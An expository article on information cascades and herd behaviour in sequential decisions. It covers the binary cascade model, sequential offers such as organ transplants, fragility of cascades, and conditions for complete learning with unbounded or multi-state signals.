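# Information cascades and social learning in queues of decision makers: welfare of finitely many people versus complete learning in the limit

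## Deciding in turn with private evidence

Social learning is the process by which people revise their beliefs after observing what others do. Economists often study it in a queue, where people decide one after another about the same uncertain thing, each with some private evidence and some knowledge of what earlier people chose. Even perfectly rational people can end up disregarding their own evidence, and everyone may then refuse a good object or take a bad one. The modern theory began with two independent papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Researchers have since applied it in law, finance, political science and zoology.

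Offers of donated kidneys are one example. When a kidney from a deceased donor becomes available in the United States, the allocation system ranks the compatible patients, and the kidney goes to the first one who accepts it. Zhang (2009), in *The Sound of Silence*, studied how patients respond to these offers. Every patient on the list can see the donor's age and other clinical measurements, and each also has private evidence, such as her physician's judgement of the kidney. Hospitals normally discard a kidney that nobody accepts within 48 hours, so patients have little chance to share what they know. The tenth patient to receive the offer knows that nine others turned it down, but not why. Their physicians may have disliked the kidney, the tissue match may have been poor, or a patient may have been too unwell for surgery that day. If her own physician thinks well of the kidney, she has to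 decide how much the nine unexplained refusals should count against that opinion.

People also copy one another for reasons unrelated to evidence. They may fear punishment for standing out, enjoy conformity, or benefit from using the same product as everyone else. Zhang chose to study kidney transplants partly because such motives are weak there. The basic theory assumes that people care about earlier choices only for the information they provide.

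### Quality, signals and Bayes' rule

A *decision maker* acts once, in her turn, to maximise her own expected payoff. Her *action* is to accept or refuse the object. Whether accepting is right depends on the object's unknown *quality*, which theorists also call the state. In most of the models, quality is either High or Low. The *prior* is the probability of High quality before anyone consults private evidence, and it already reflects public information such as the donor's age.

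A simple payoff rule comes from *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (Akkar, 2025), which models a seller who offers an asset to one buyer after another. Accepting costs *c*, which is between 0 and 1. The asset is worth 1 if its quality is High and 0 if it is Low, so a decision maker who accepts either gains 1 − *c* or loses *c*. If she refuses, she gets zero. She should therefore accept if she thinks the probability of High quality is above *c* and refuse if she thinks it is below. In the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, *c* is one half, so she accepts whenever she thinks High is more likely than Low.

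A *private signal* is evidence about quality that only one decision maker sees. The standard models assume that signals are independent given quality. For example, two physicians' opinions of a kidney tend to agree only because both depend on the kidney's actual quality, not because the physicians trained together or read the same faulty scan. The strength of a signal is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the signal when quality is High divided by its probability when quality is Low. A ratio above 1 favors High, a ratio below 1 favors Low, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

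Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of High quality are the probability of High divided by the probability of Low. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The probability that quality is High and the signal appears equals the prior probability of High times the probability of the signal given High. The same formula holds for Low. Dividing the probability for High by the one for Low gives the posterior odds, because the overall probability of the signal cancels.

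Suppose High and Low are equally likely, so the prior odds of High are 1. A signal has accuracy 0.8, meaning that it is good with probability 0.8 when quality is High and 0.2 when quality is Low. The likelihood ratio of a good signal is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so one good signal gives posterior odds of 4, a probability of 0.8. A bad signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so one bad signal gives a probability of 0.2. The likelihood ratios of independent signals multiply. Two good signals give odds of 16, a probability of about 0.94, while one good and one bad signal leave the odds at 1.

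In practice, the prior need not be 50-50. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (Doval, Echenique and colleagues, 2024) fits a model of this type to offers of donated lungs and estimates a prior probability of High quality of 0.38 and a signal accuracy of 0.85. By the same arithmetic, a good signal raises this probability to about 0.78 and a bad one lowers it to about 0.10.

Decision makers see their own signals but usually see only the actions of their predecessors. The *public belief* is the probability of High quality given only what an observer can infer from those actions. It changes by the same rule, because an action also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that action when quality is High divided by its probability when quality is Low. If the first person accepts on a good signal and refuses on a bad one, her action reveals her signal completely, and a refusal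 multiplies the public odds by 1/4. The second person then combines the new public odds with her own signal, so a good signal after a refusal brings her back to even odds.

Actions are often coarser than that. For example, a signal might be good, middling or bad, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when quality is High and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 when it is Low. The prior is even and the cost of accepting is 0.6. The first person accepts only on a good signal, because a middling one leaves her probability of High quality at one half. A refusal therefore has probability 0.4 under High quality and 0.9 under Low, a likelihood ratio of 4/9. If her signal was middling, it gave her no information about quality, yet everyone after her sees a refusal and lowers the probability of High quality to about 0.31.

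Differences in tastes and circumstances make it even harder to infer a person's signal from her choice. In Zhang's example, a patient receives a favourable signal about a kidney but declines it because the tissue match is poor. Her signal might raise the next patient's opinion of the kidney if she could pass it on, but her refusal alone can only lower that opinion or leave it unchanged.

### Two kinds of queue

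In the *standard sequence*, everyone acts and each person sees all earlier actions. Farmers who decide in turn whether to plant a new variety of corn are in roughly this position, because one farmer's choice does not use up the seed and neighbours can see who planted and who did not. People see both acceptances and refusals, so the public belief can move up as well as down.

In a *sequential offer*, one object is offered to people in turn until someone accepts it, so an offer reaches a person only if everyone before her refused. Donated organs are offered this way, as are assets that an owner offers privately to one buyer at a time. Many loan applications also fit, since a borrower whom one bank turns away can try the next. The theory has included this case from the start. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues first illustrates a cascade with an academic manuscript that is submitted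 to one journal after another. They pointed out that only rejections can cascade there, because a single acceptance ends the process.

In a sequential offer, the tenth person can face only one record, nine refusals, because an earlier acceptance would have removed the object. Earlier decisions can therefore discourage people from accepting but never encourage them. In a standard sequence, the tenth person could in principle face any of 512 different records of acceptance and refusal.

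Objects that travel far down such a queue are also worse on average than those at its head, because others have refused them. Economists call this *adverse selection*. Suppose again that signals have accuracy 0.8, and that the first two people each accept on a good signal and refuse on a bad one. Out of 100 High-quality objects, about 20 reach the second person and 4 reach the third. Out of 100 Low-quality objects, 80 reach the second person and 64 reach the third. If the two types start out equally common, the share of High quality is 50 per cent at the first position, 20 per cent at the second and about 6 per cent at the third.

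Sequential offers differ in how much a person knows about her place in line. A patient who receives a lung offer learns her position in the order of priority, as Doval and colleagues describe. A buyer in Akkar's model does not know how many others the seller has already visited, and can infer only that any earlier buyers said no. As examples from real markets, Akkar cites credit scores in the United States and Britain, which mask a borrower's recent applications, and houses, which an owner can list afresh if they fail to sell. A buyer who reasons correctly still takes hidden rejections into account, but she has to average over how many there may have been.

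### Two questions about a queue

*Complete learning* means that the public belief converges to the truth as the queue's length goes to infinity, towards 1 if quality is High and towards 0 if it is Low. This criterion best suits the standard sequence, where there is always a next person and the record keeps growing. In a sequential offer, the record stops at the first acceptance, so the corresponding test is whether, as the number of potential takers grows, the object is almost surely accepted if its quality is High and almost surely never accepted if it is Low.

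One can also ask how much N people gain in total, for some given N such as the sixty patients on a list. *Total surplus* is the expected gain from accepting High quality minus the expected loss from accepting Low quality, over the whole queue. For a sequential offer, Akkar writes it as

(1 − *c*) × P(quality is High and someone accepts) − *c* × P(quality is Low and someone accepts).

With a single decision maker, an even prior, a cost of one half and a signal of accuracy 0.8, the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, and the surplus is 0.15. Perfect knowledge of quality would give 0.25, and no evidence would give zero, since accepting at even odds gains nothing on average. In a sequential offer, the ceiling stays at 0.25 however long the queue is, because at most one person gets the object. In a standard sequence of N people, everyone can gain, so the ceiling is 0.25 times N.

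Akkar observes that most of the literature focuses on learning in the limit. His own results concern the welfare of finitely many people. One might expect the two questions to have the same answer, because if a queue eventually settles on the truth, a growing share of the people in it must choose well. Whatever prevents learning in a long queue would also seem to deprive people in a short one of its gains.

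### What one person's choice does for the next

If people could pass on their signals as well as their actions, a long queue would become almost certain of the object's quality. With signals of accuracy 0.8 and a High-quality object, twenty people will on average see sixteen good signals and four bad ones. The bad ones cancel four of the good, and the remaining twelve multiply the odds that the object is High quality by 4 to the twelfth power, which is more than sixteen million. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, uses this case as its benchmark. It attributes the shortfall from the benchmark to people seeing actions instead of signals and having no reason to make their own actions informative.

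The second source is an *information externality*. An externality is an effect on other people that the person who causes it does not take into account. Here, each person chooses what is best for herself, given what she knows, without considering what her action teaches those who come later.

Suppose a standard sequence has a cost of one half and signals of accuracy 0.8, and the public odds of High quality are 1 to 5 when one person's turn comes. A good signal would raise her odds only to 4 to 5, which is still below even, so she refuses whichever signal she has. Theorists call this an information cascade. Her refusal is equally likely whether or not quality is High, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the public odds unchanged. The next person therefore refuses as well and gains nothing.

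Suppose she followed her signal anyway. She would see a good signal with probability 0.3 and then lose about 0.056 on average by accepting, so her expected loss before seeing the signal is about 0.017. But her action would now reveal her signal. After an acceptance, the public odds would be 4 to 5, and a second good signal would make accepting worthwhile for the next person. That person's expected gain would rise from zero to about 0.037, more than twice the first person's expected loss, and everyone further back could use the information too. She refuses anyway, because none of this gain goes to her.

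In a sequential offer, the externality works only through refusals, because nobody decides after an acceptance. A refusal is worse news when the person who refused was less demanding. In the three-signal example, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 4/9 if the person accepts only on a good signal, and 1/6 if she also accepts on a middling signal and so refuses only on a bad one. Each person sets her standard to suit herself, but it determines both which objects are passed on and what the next person can infer from receiving one.

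Akkar contrasts this with a model by Chen, Ekmekci and Lauermann in which an organiser approaches voters one at a time in search of a veto. Those voters all want somebody to block a bad reform, so each reasons as if she were the last who could block it. A buyer in Akkar's market wants only to avoid making a bad purchase herself. She considers the refusals that probably came before her and ignores the buyers who may come after.

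## How an information cascade forms

In a standard sequence, people can stop using their own signals after only two choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed this in 1992 with a model in which High and Low quality are equally likely and accepting costs one half. Each private signal is good or bad, and all signals have the same accuracy *p*, between one half and 1. A person who is indifferent between the two actions tosses a fair coin.

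### The first three people

If each signal is correct with probability 0.7, a good signal multiplies the odds of High quality by 7/3 and a bad one by 3/7. The first person follows her signal, so her action reveals it.

Suppose the first person accepts. If the second person also has a good signal, she accepts too. If her signal is bad, it cancels the good signal she infers from the first person's choice, so her odds return to even and she tosses the coin. A refusal therefore reveals a bad signal, but an acceptance could follow from either signal. She accepts with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if quality is High and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is Low. Her acceptance multiplies the public odds by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31, while the first person's multiplied them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

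After two acceptances, the third person starts from public odds of about 3.05. A bad signal would lower her odds to 1.31, still better than even, so she accepts whichever signal she has. She is in a cascade, and everyone after her accepts too. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals. If the first two people choose differently, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

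| First two actions | Probability if High | Probability if Low | Public belief in High | What the third person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.753 | Accepts on either signal |
| One accepts, one refuses | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.500 | Follows her signal |
| Both refuse | 0.195 | 0.595 | 0.247 | Refuses on either signal |

Acceptances and refusals continue to cancel in this way, so the next person needs to know only the difference between their numbers, not the full record. When the numbers are equal, she follows her signal. When acceptances lead by one, she accepts on a good signal and tosses the coin on a bad one. When they lead by two, she accepts whatever her signal. The same rules apply in reverse when refusals lead.

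A cascade eventually starts with probability one. It never starts only if the first two people choose differently, then the next two, and so on forever. Each pair chooses differently with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is always below one quarter, so the chance that ten people choose without starting a cascade is less than one in a thousand.

Bikhchandani and colleagues extended the result to any finite number of signal values and quality levels, under mild conditions. If people kept using their signals forever, their actions would keep supplying evidence, and the public belief would eventually come so close to certainty that no single signal could change anyone's choice. People would then stop using their signals, which contradicts the assumption that they never stop. The argument requires a limit on how strong one signal can be, which a finite set of imperfect signals guarantees.

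### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose quality is High. For the first two people both to accept, the first must have a good signal, and the second must have either a good signal or a bad one and a favourable coin. The probability is *p* × (*p* + (1 − *p*)/2), which equals *p*(*p* + 1)/2. With probability *p*(1 − *p*) the two people split and the process starts again. If *C* is the probability that the queue ends in the correct cascade, then

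*C* = *p*(*p* + 1)/2 + *p*(1 − *p*) × *C*,

and solving for *C* gives

*C* = *p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

By symmetry, the formula also holds when quality is Low and the correct cascade is one of refusals. With accuracy 0.7, *C* is 1.19/1.58, or 0.753. A person who decided alone would be right with probability 0.70, so watching everyone who came before adds about five percentage points, however long the queue is. If all signals were public, the twenty-first person would be right with probability about 0.97, and this probability would approach 1 for people further back in the queue.

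Most of the small gain comes by the third position. The second person gains nothing, because she tosses a coin when her signal conflicts with the first person's choice, and her chance of being right stays at 0.70. The third person is right with probability 0.742. The probability then rises slowly to 0.753 as the queues not yet in a cascade enter one.

In the 2021 version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues measured how far the queue closes the gap between the accuracy of one person acting alone and perfect accuracy. If one person alone is right with probability 0.7, the queue closes about 18 per cent of the gap. The share never reaches one half, and it falls towards zero as signals become noisier. Cascades still form quickly when signals are very noisy, because the public belief only has to outweigh one person's signal, and a noisy signal is easy to outweigh.

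The exact figures depend on the assumption that an indifferent person flips a coin. In a revised version of the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed instead that she follows her own signal. The second person's action then always reveals her signal, so two matching actions are as informative as two matching signals. The probability of a correct cascade becomes *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which is 0.845 at accuracy 0.7. Learning still stops at the first pair of matching choices, so about 15 per cent of queues settle permanently on the wrong action.

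### The same signals in a different order

Suppose the first four signals are good, good, bad and bad. The first two people accept, the third and fourth ignore their bad signals, and everyone accepts from then on. If the order is bad, bad, good and good, everyone refuses. If the signals were public, the fifth person would be at even odds in both cases. Theorists use the term *path dependence* when the outcome depends on the order in which evidence arrives as well as on its content.

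Banerjee opened his 1992 paper with a more extreme case. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and the prior probability that A is better is 51 per cent. Ninety-nine of them have signals that favour B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so he follows the prior and also goes to A. He would have chosen A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from his choice. All hundred end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

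Banerjee chose that order of signals to make his point, but less contrived failures would also be common. If B is in fact better and signals have accuracy 0.7, everyone ends up at A with probability about 0.38. A single early signal for A is enough to start a cascade on A, while a cascade on B needs two B signals in a row. The slight prior advantage of A settles the choice when signals cancel out, as the coin does in the other model, so cascades do not need exact ties.

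### Cascades, herds and conformity

In a cascade, a decision maker's best action does not depend on her private signal. In a *herd*, everyone from some point on takes the same action, whether or not they ignore their signals. Banerjee used "herd behavior" for what most later writers call a cascade, and some writers still use the two words interchangeably.

A herd can be identified from people's choices alone, but identifying a cascade also requires knowing what each person would have done with a different signal. In the binary model a cascade always produces a herd, because each choice in it reveals nothing new and the next person, who has the same kind of signal, faces the same problem. In other models, a much better-informed person who arrives late in the queue may act on her own evidence even though the people just before her were in a cascade. A herd can also form without a cascade if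 signals are sometimes strong enough to overturn any public belief, since each person in the herd would have chosen differently on a strong enough signal. A long run of refusals therefore does not prove that anyone disregarded her own evidence.

Bikhchandani and colleagues argued that conformity based on punishment or a liking for agreement responds to new evidence differently from a cascade. Where deviants face sanctions, each additional conformist tends to increase the penalty for deviating, so the common behaviour becomes more stable as it spreads. News about the quality of the choice need not change this, since people may already know that the choice is bad and go along anyway. Acceptances made after a cascade has begun add no evidence, so they do not make the behaviour more stable.

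### Why a little evidence can break a cascade

With accuracy 0.7, the public odds in a cascade of acceptances stay at 3.05 no matter how many people have joined. A person with a bad signal accepts at odds of 1.31, which is a probability of only 57 per cent that the object is good. She would change her mind if bad public news lowered the odds by a factor of more than 1.31. A public signal with an accuracy of just 0.57 could do that, even though it is much weaker evidence than the signal each person already holds.

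In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade *fragile* if one public signal of the same quality as a single private signal could make the next person's action depend on her own signal again. When bad public news breaks a cascade of acceptance in this way, people with good private signals still accept, but their choices once again inform those behind them. A new cascade then forms, possibly on the same action as before.

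Even rare public disclosures make a correct cascade more likely in a long queue. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade when signals have accuracy 0.75. The chance is 0.81 without public disclosures. It rises to 0.86 if, on average, one extra signal of that accuracy becomes public per thousand people, and to 0.98 if ten do.

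People who ignore others can have a similar effect. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied a queue in which some people always follow their own signals, and nobody can tell who they are. In a wrong cascade, most of these people's signals contradict the crowd, so dissenting choices appear more often than in a correct one. Later people can count the dissenters to work out which kind of cascade they are probably in.

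Independent people must become rarer over time, because they keep making mistakes, but not too quickly. Peres and colleagues proved that the best long-run arrangement makes the person at position *t* independent with a probability proportional to 1/*t*, and that the chance of a wrong choice then also falls in proportion to 1/*t*. For signals of accuracy 0.7, their formula gives a probability of independence of about 24/*t* and an error of about 7/*t* when *t* is large. The thousandth person would therefore have roughly a one in forty chance of acting independently, and the chance of error would be below one per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in the ordinary binary model.

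The mere possibility that quality has changed can also break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered a queue with signals of accuracy 0.9 in which, just before the 101st person decides, there is a 10 per cent chance that quality is drawn afresh. A fresh draw gives the same result half the time, so the chance that quality changes is only 5 per cent. Yet the chance that the common behaviour reverses is more than 9 per cent. Before the possible change, the cascade is right with probability 0.940. Allowing for a fresh draw lowers this to 0.896, just below the accuracy of one signal, so the 101st person follows her own signal and the process restarts.

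The example is close to a threshold. With accuracy 0.7, the public belief would fall only from 0.753 to 0.728, and the cascade would survive. The chance of a fresh draw would have to exceed about 21 per cent to break it. New evidence about as strong as a private signal can therefore break a cascade, but weaker grounds for doubt may not.

Some historical episodes look like fragile cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite tonsillectomy, which doctors performed on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others three times as much, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. They also cite a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent two years later because the villagers had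 decided that it tasted worse. This case fits less well, because the growers learned about the corn by eating it, and in the model nobody learns from results. Neither case can be confirmed as a cascade, because the evidence doesn't show what any doctor or grower privately believed before copying the others.

### Banerjee's search for the one right option

In the formal model that follows his restaurant example, Banerjee has people choose from a continuous range of options, represented by the numbers from 0 to 1. Only one option is right, and everyone who chooses it receives the same reward. Everyone else gets nothing, even if their choice is very close. Each person receives a signal with probability α. A signal indicates one option, which is correct with probability β and otherwise random. People see which options their predecessors chose but not whether they had signals.

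The first person follows her signal if she has one. Otherwise, she chooses option 0 by convention, which shows that she had no signal. A second person without a signal copies the first. If the second person's signal differs from the first person's, she has no reason to prefer either one. Banerjee assumed that she then follows her own, which makes herding less likely.

Now suppose the first two people chose the same option, other than 0, and the third has a signal for a different one. The first person's signal is as reliable as the third's. The second person may have copied the first, but she may also have received a signal for the same option, and two independent signals would almost never agree unless both were right. This possibility makes their option more likely to be right than the one the third person's signal favors, so she abandons her signal. Everyone after her does the same, except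 a person whose signal matches an option that someone has already chosen, since such a match shows that the option is right.

A wrong herd forms if the first signal is wrong and an uninformed person copies a predecessor before anyone receives a correct signal. The probability that nobody ever chooses the right option, however large the population, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)).

If half the people have signals and half of the signals are correct, this comes to one third. If the same people had decided without watching each other, about a quarter of them would have chosen correctly, and in a large population at least one person would almost certainly have chosen the right option.

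### Richer sets of actions

A natural objection is that cascades arise because people must express a finely graded belief through a crude choice. People who are 57 per cent and 95 per cent confident both accept. If people could choose how much to invest, their choices might reveal their beliefs, and those who came later could infer every signal.

Banerjee accepted much of this. He described a model in which people take turns estimating an unknown average. Each person sees one noisy measurement and all earlier estimates, and her loss grows with the square of her error. Each estimate reveals the information behind it, and the estimates almost surely converge to the truth. He expected the same result in most settings where payoffs are continuous and the choices are as varied as the signals. The result does not hold in his own continuous model because a near miss has zero payoff, so a slight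 change in a person's evidence gives her no reason to change her choice slightly.

Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, examined how the outcome depends on the set of available actions. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues' summary of his results, wrong cascades are always possible when the actions are separate points, and can occur even when the actions form several intervals with gaps between them. The possibility of a wrong cascade depends on whether every small change in belief changes the best action.

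In the survey's numerical example, quality is 1 if High and 0 if Low, and each person picks a number to minimise her expected squared distance from it. If she can pick any number between 0 and 1, she picks her probability of High quality, and everyone can infer her signal. If she can pick only 0 or 1 and her signal has accuracy 0.7, she follows her signal, with an expected loss of 0.3. Adding one half as an option hurts her successors. It gives the first person an expected loss of only 0.25, so she chooses it whichever signal she gets, and the cascade starts with her. Five evenly spaced actions work much better. But if signals have accuracy 0.51, even 49 such actions do no better than three, because the first person's belief of 0.51 or 0.49 is still closest to one half.

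A continuous range of actions can also fail to prevent a cascade if the range ends too early. In another example from the survey, people can pick any number up to 3/4, so everyone whose belief is above 3/4 picks 3/4. With signals of accuracy 0.7, a cascade at 3/4 begins once the public record contains three more good signals than bad ones. If quality is Low, this happens about 8 per cent of the time, and everyone afterwards picks 3/4.

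*Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces* (Huck and Oechssler, 1997) finds cascades even without such a limit and with payoffs that reward actions close to the best one. In its model, the possible actions lie on a circle, and each person wants to be as close as possible to an unknown point. Each person's signal indicates, with some error, which of two arcs contains the point. The best choice is always the middle of one arc or the other, because the two midpoints lie opposite each other and no compromise between them does better. People therefore use only these two points, and a cascade starts with probability one. Cascades disappear if signals distinguish three arcs instead of two, but the example still refutes the general claim that continuous actions rule out cascades.

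The objection is therefore strongest when people can adjust the size of their commitment, as an investor can when deciding how many shares to buy, and weaker when they can only accept or refuse, as when a patient is offered a kidney.

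## When a queue eventually learns the truth

In the binary model, people stop learning because no signal can multiply the odds by more than a fixed factor, and the public belief soon outweighs that factor. Real evidence varies more in strength. Most kidney scans leave some doubt, but an occasional one is nearly conclusive. If signals can sometimes be that strong, people in a standard sequence need not stop learning.

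### Beliefs, actions and the chance of being right

Complete learning requires the public belief to converge to the truth. One could instead require that everyone from some point on takes the right action, or that the probability of a right choice approaches 1 further back in the queue. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that these requirements are equivalent with two quality levels, two actions and shared preferences.

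*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000), the paper that established when a queue learns, provides the link between beliefs and actions. Suppose someone refuses after a long run of acceptances. Refusing was her best choice given the whole public record and her own signal. The next person does not know her signal, but refusing was best after any signal that could have led her to refuse, so it is also best on average over those signals. He must therefore favour refusal too before he looks at his own signal, however many acceptances came earlier. Smith and Sørensen call this the *overturning principle*.

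If the public belief converges to certainty of High quality, refusals must eventually stop, because they would keep pushing the belief back down. Everyone then accepts, and the chance of a right choice approaches 1. Conversely, the chance of a right choice can approach 1 only if the public belief approaches certainty. If the belief settles at 0.9, for example, people far back in the queue are wrong one time in ten. A rational observer has no chance of becoming certain of something false.

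### Why the public belief settles

*Observational Learning*, an encyclopedia entry by Smith and Sørensen, illustrates their argument with an example. Each person sees a number between 0 and 1, which is the probability she would assign to High quality if she started from even odds. All numbers are equally common overall, but large ones are more common when quality is High and small ones when it is Low. A signal of 0.99 multiplies the odds of High by 99, and one of 0.999 by 999, so the signals are unbounded.

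With an even prior and a cost of one half, each acceptance adds 2 to the public odds of High, and each refusal adds 2 to the public odds of Low. The odds of High are 3 after one acceptance and 5 after two. A refusal at that point raises the odds of Low from 1/5 to 2.2.

The public belief is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, because an observer who expected her belief to rise would already have reason to raise it. After one acceptance, the public belief is 0.75. The second person accepts with probability 0.84, which raises the belief to 0.83, and refuses with probability 0.16, which lowers it to 0.30, so the expected belief is still 0.75. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale that stays between fixed limits converges with probability one. The public belief stays between 0 and 1, so it converges.

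The public belief cannot settle at an uncertain value where people's actions still depend on their signals. Near such a value, each action would supply roughly the same amount of evidence, and an endless series of actions would push the belief to certainty, just as endless tosses of a biased coin reveal the bias. The belief must therefore settle either at certainty or at a value where no signal can change anyone's action. With unbounded signals, no such value exists short of certainty, because some signal is always strong enough to outweigh the public belief.

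It remains to rule out certainty of the wrong answer. If quality is High, the odds of Low are also a martingale. In the example, they start at 1. The first person accepts with probability 3/4, which lowers the odds to 1/3, and refuses with probability 1/4, which raises them to 3, so their average is still 1. Since odds are never negative, the chance that they exceed 1,000 at any given position is at most one in 1,000, and the chance that they grow without limit is zero. The public belief therefore converges to the truth.

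Nobody in this queue is ever in a cascade. If the first hundred people accept, the odds of High rise to 201 to 1, but the next person would still refuse if her signal were below about 0.005. Her refusal would cut the odds to about 1 to 2. If quality is High, refusals become unlikely so quickly as acceptances accumulate that with probability 2/π, about 64 per cent, nobody ever refuses. If quality is Low, someone is certain to refuse eventually.

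### Herds in which nobody ignores her signal

Now suppose signals take only values between 1/3 and 2/3, again equally common overall. A signal can at most double or halve the odds. People would ignore their signals if the public odds of High were 2 or more, or one half or less, so the public belief can settle without reaching the truth.

One to five acceptances in a row give public odds of 1.40, 1.65, 1.80, 1.89 and 1.94, which approach 2 but never reach it. The sixth person still refuses on the worst signals, which she has a 1.4 per cent chance of receiving if quality is High, and her refusal would return the odds almost exactly to even. Yet the public belief must converge, so contrary actions eventually stop and a herd forms. Smith and Sørensen call this a *limit cascade*, in which the public belief approaches the region where signals no longer matter but never enters it, so each person's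 action still depends at least slightly on her signal.

The martingale property also gives the probability of a wrong herd. If quality is High, the odds of Low start at 1 and must end at either 1/2 or 2. Their average stays at 1 only if they end at 1/2 with probability two thirds and at 2 with probability one third, so a third of queues offered a High-quality object settle on refusing it. A person acting alone would be right about 58 per cent of the time, and an endless queue raises this only to 67 per cent.

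A limit cascade and a true cascade leave almost the same record of actions, and both are fragile, but *Observational Learning* treats true cascades as the exception. A true cascade cannot start partway through the queue if the logarithm of the signal's likelihood ratio has a log-concave distribution. Most familiar continuous distributions, including the normal, satisfy this condition. The binary model and its relatives violate it because their signals take only a few separate values.

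Some continuous signals violate it too. Suppose signals again range from 1/3 to 2/3 but cluster near the two ends, with very few in the middle. In the entry's example, at a cost of one half, one acceptance raises the odds to 1.67 and a second raises them to 2.12. No signal can outweigh odds that high, so the third person is in a true cascade.

Signals can also be unbounded in one direction only. If good news can be arbitrarily strong but bad news cannot, a wrong herd of refusals always breaks eventually, while a wrong herd of acceptances may last forever. (In a sequential offer only a herd of refusals can form, so it is the strength of good news that matters there.)

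### People who err and people who disagree

The overturning principle requires everyone to trust that everyone else is rational. Smith and Sørensen doubt that one dissenter could reverse the opinion of a million people. They consider a queue in which 10 per cent of people always accept and 10 per cent always refuse, whatever their evidence. With the unbounded signals above, a refusal at public odds of 201 lowers the odds only to about 186, because it probably came from someone who always refuses. The rational people's actions still carry some evidence, so the public belief still converges to the truth. But because one dissenter no longer overturns the record, convergence alone does not guarantee a herd, even among the rational. Smith and Sørensen proved that the rational people herd if signals are bounded and those near the bounds are not too rare. An outsider would still see both actions,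 because some people never respond to evidence.

Differences in preferences can impair learning more. Suppose some people gain by accepting when quality is High and others when it is Low. A good signal makes the first group keener to accept and the second group less so. At some public belief the two effects may cancel, so that an acceptance is equally likely under High and Low quality. Everyone is still using her signal, but her action gives others no information about quality. Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning* and proved that the public belief can converge to such a point, with people divided between the two actions forever.

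### More than two possible states

With two quality levels, finitely many actions and shared preferences, whether a queue learns depends only on its signals. Preferences also matter when there are three or more levels, and learning must then be defined more carefully. If the same action is best at two levels, people can choose well without telling them apart. Theorists therefore use *adequate learning*, which means that, further and further down the queue, a person's expected payoff approaches what she would get if she knew the quality level.

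*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (Kartik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem to a test of one person's decision. A belief is *stationary* if the same action is best after every signal that a person holding it could receive. A belief has *adequate knowledge* if one action is best in every state it leaves possible. Adequate learning occurs for every prior exactly when all stationary beliefs have adequate knowledge. That is, whenever knowing the state would still help, some signal must be able to change the person's action. The theorem also covers queues in which people see only some of their predecessors, such as the person just before them, provided that people do not keep relying on the same few early choices.

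Suppose an asset is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued, and call these states 1, 2 and 3. Each signal is the state's number plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A very low signal is overwhelming evidence for state 1, and a very high one for state 3. No signal is overwhelming evidence for state 2, because a signal near 2 also fits the neighbouring states fairly well. If the three states are equally likely at first, even the best signal for state 2, which is exactly 2, raises its probability from 0.33 to only 0.45.

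Kartik and colleagues showed that learning can fail or succeed with these signals, depending on what people want. In the first case, accepting is right in states 1 and 3, refusing is right in state 2, and the stakes are equal. For example, a speculator might buy an undervalued asset because she expects a recovery and an overvalued one because she hopes to ride a bubble. The first person accepts whatever her signal is, because no signal makes her think state 2 is more likely than not. Everyone after her does the same, even if the asset is fairly valued and refusing is right.

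Now suppose that one action is right in state 1 and the other is right in states 2 and 3. A high enough signal will convince a person who leans towards state 1 that the state is not 1. That is enough for her to switch to the other action, even without strong evidence for state 2 in particular. The queue therefore learns the right action.

Kartik and colleagues propose a general condition called *excludability*. For any two actions A and B, signals must be able to make a person arbitrarily sure that A is better than B, and also that B is better than A, whatever belief she starts from. Normally distributed signals meet this condition whenever people's ranking of any two actions changes at most once as the state rises. Requiring unbounded signals is more demanding, because a single signal must then be able to make a person nearly certain of any given state.

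Under excludability, a single person may be able to reject a wrong action without being able to find the right one. Suppose people gain only by naming the correct state, signals are normal as before, and the prior probabilities of states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first person never names state 2, whatever her signal, because even a signal of exactly 2 leaves each of the other states more likely. If she names state 1, the public probabilities become 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. Because state 3 is now less likely, the second person names state 2 if her signal falls between about 2.71 and 2.95.

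Kartik and colleagues proved that when excludability fails and the number of states is finite, a wrong herd can occur for some pair of actions and some prior. This leaves open what happens with other priors or a larger set of actions, and Chen (2026) addresses both questions in *Herding with Multiple States*. In the speculators' case, Chen adds the option of selling a small amount, which is best when the asset is overvalued. Learning then succeeds from every prior, although excludability still fails. High signals now lead people to sell, which interrupts the run of purchases and gives later people new evidence even when selling is a mistake.

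### When the prior decides

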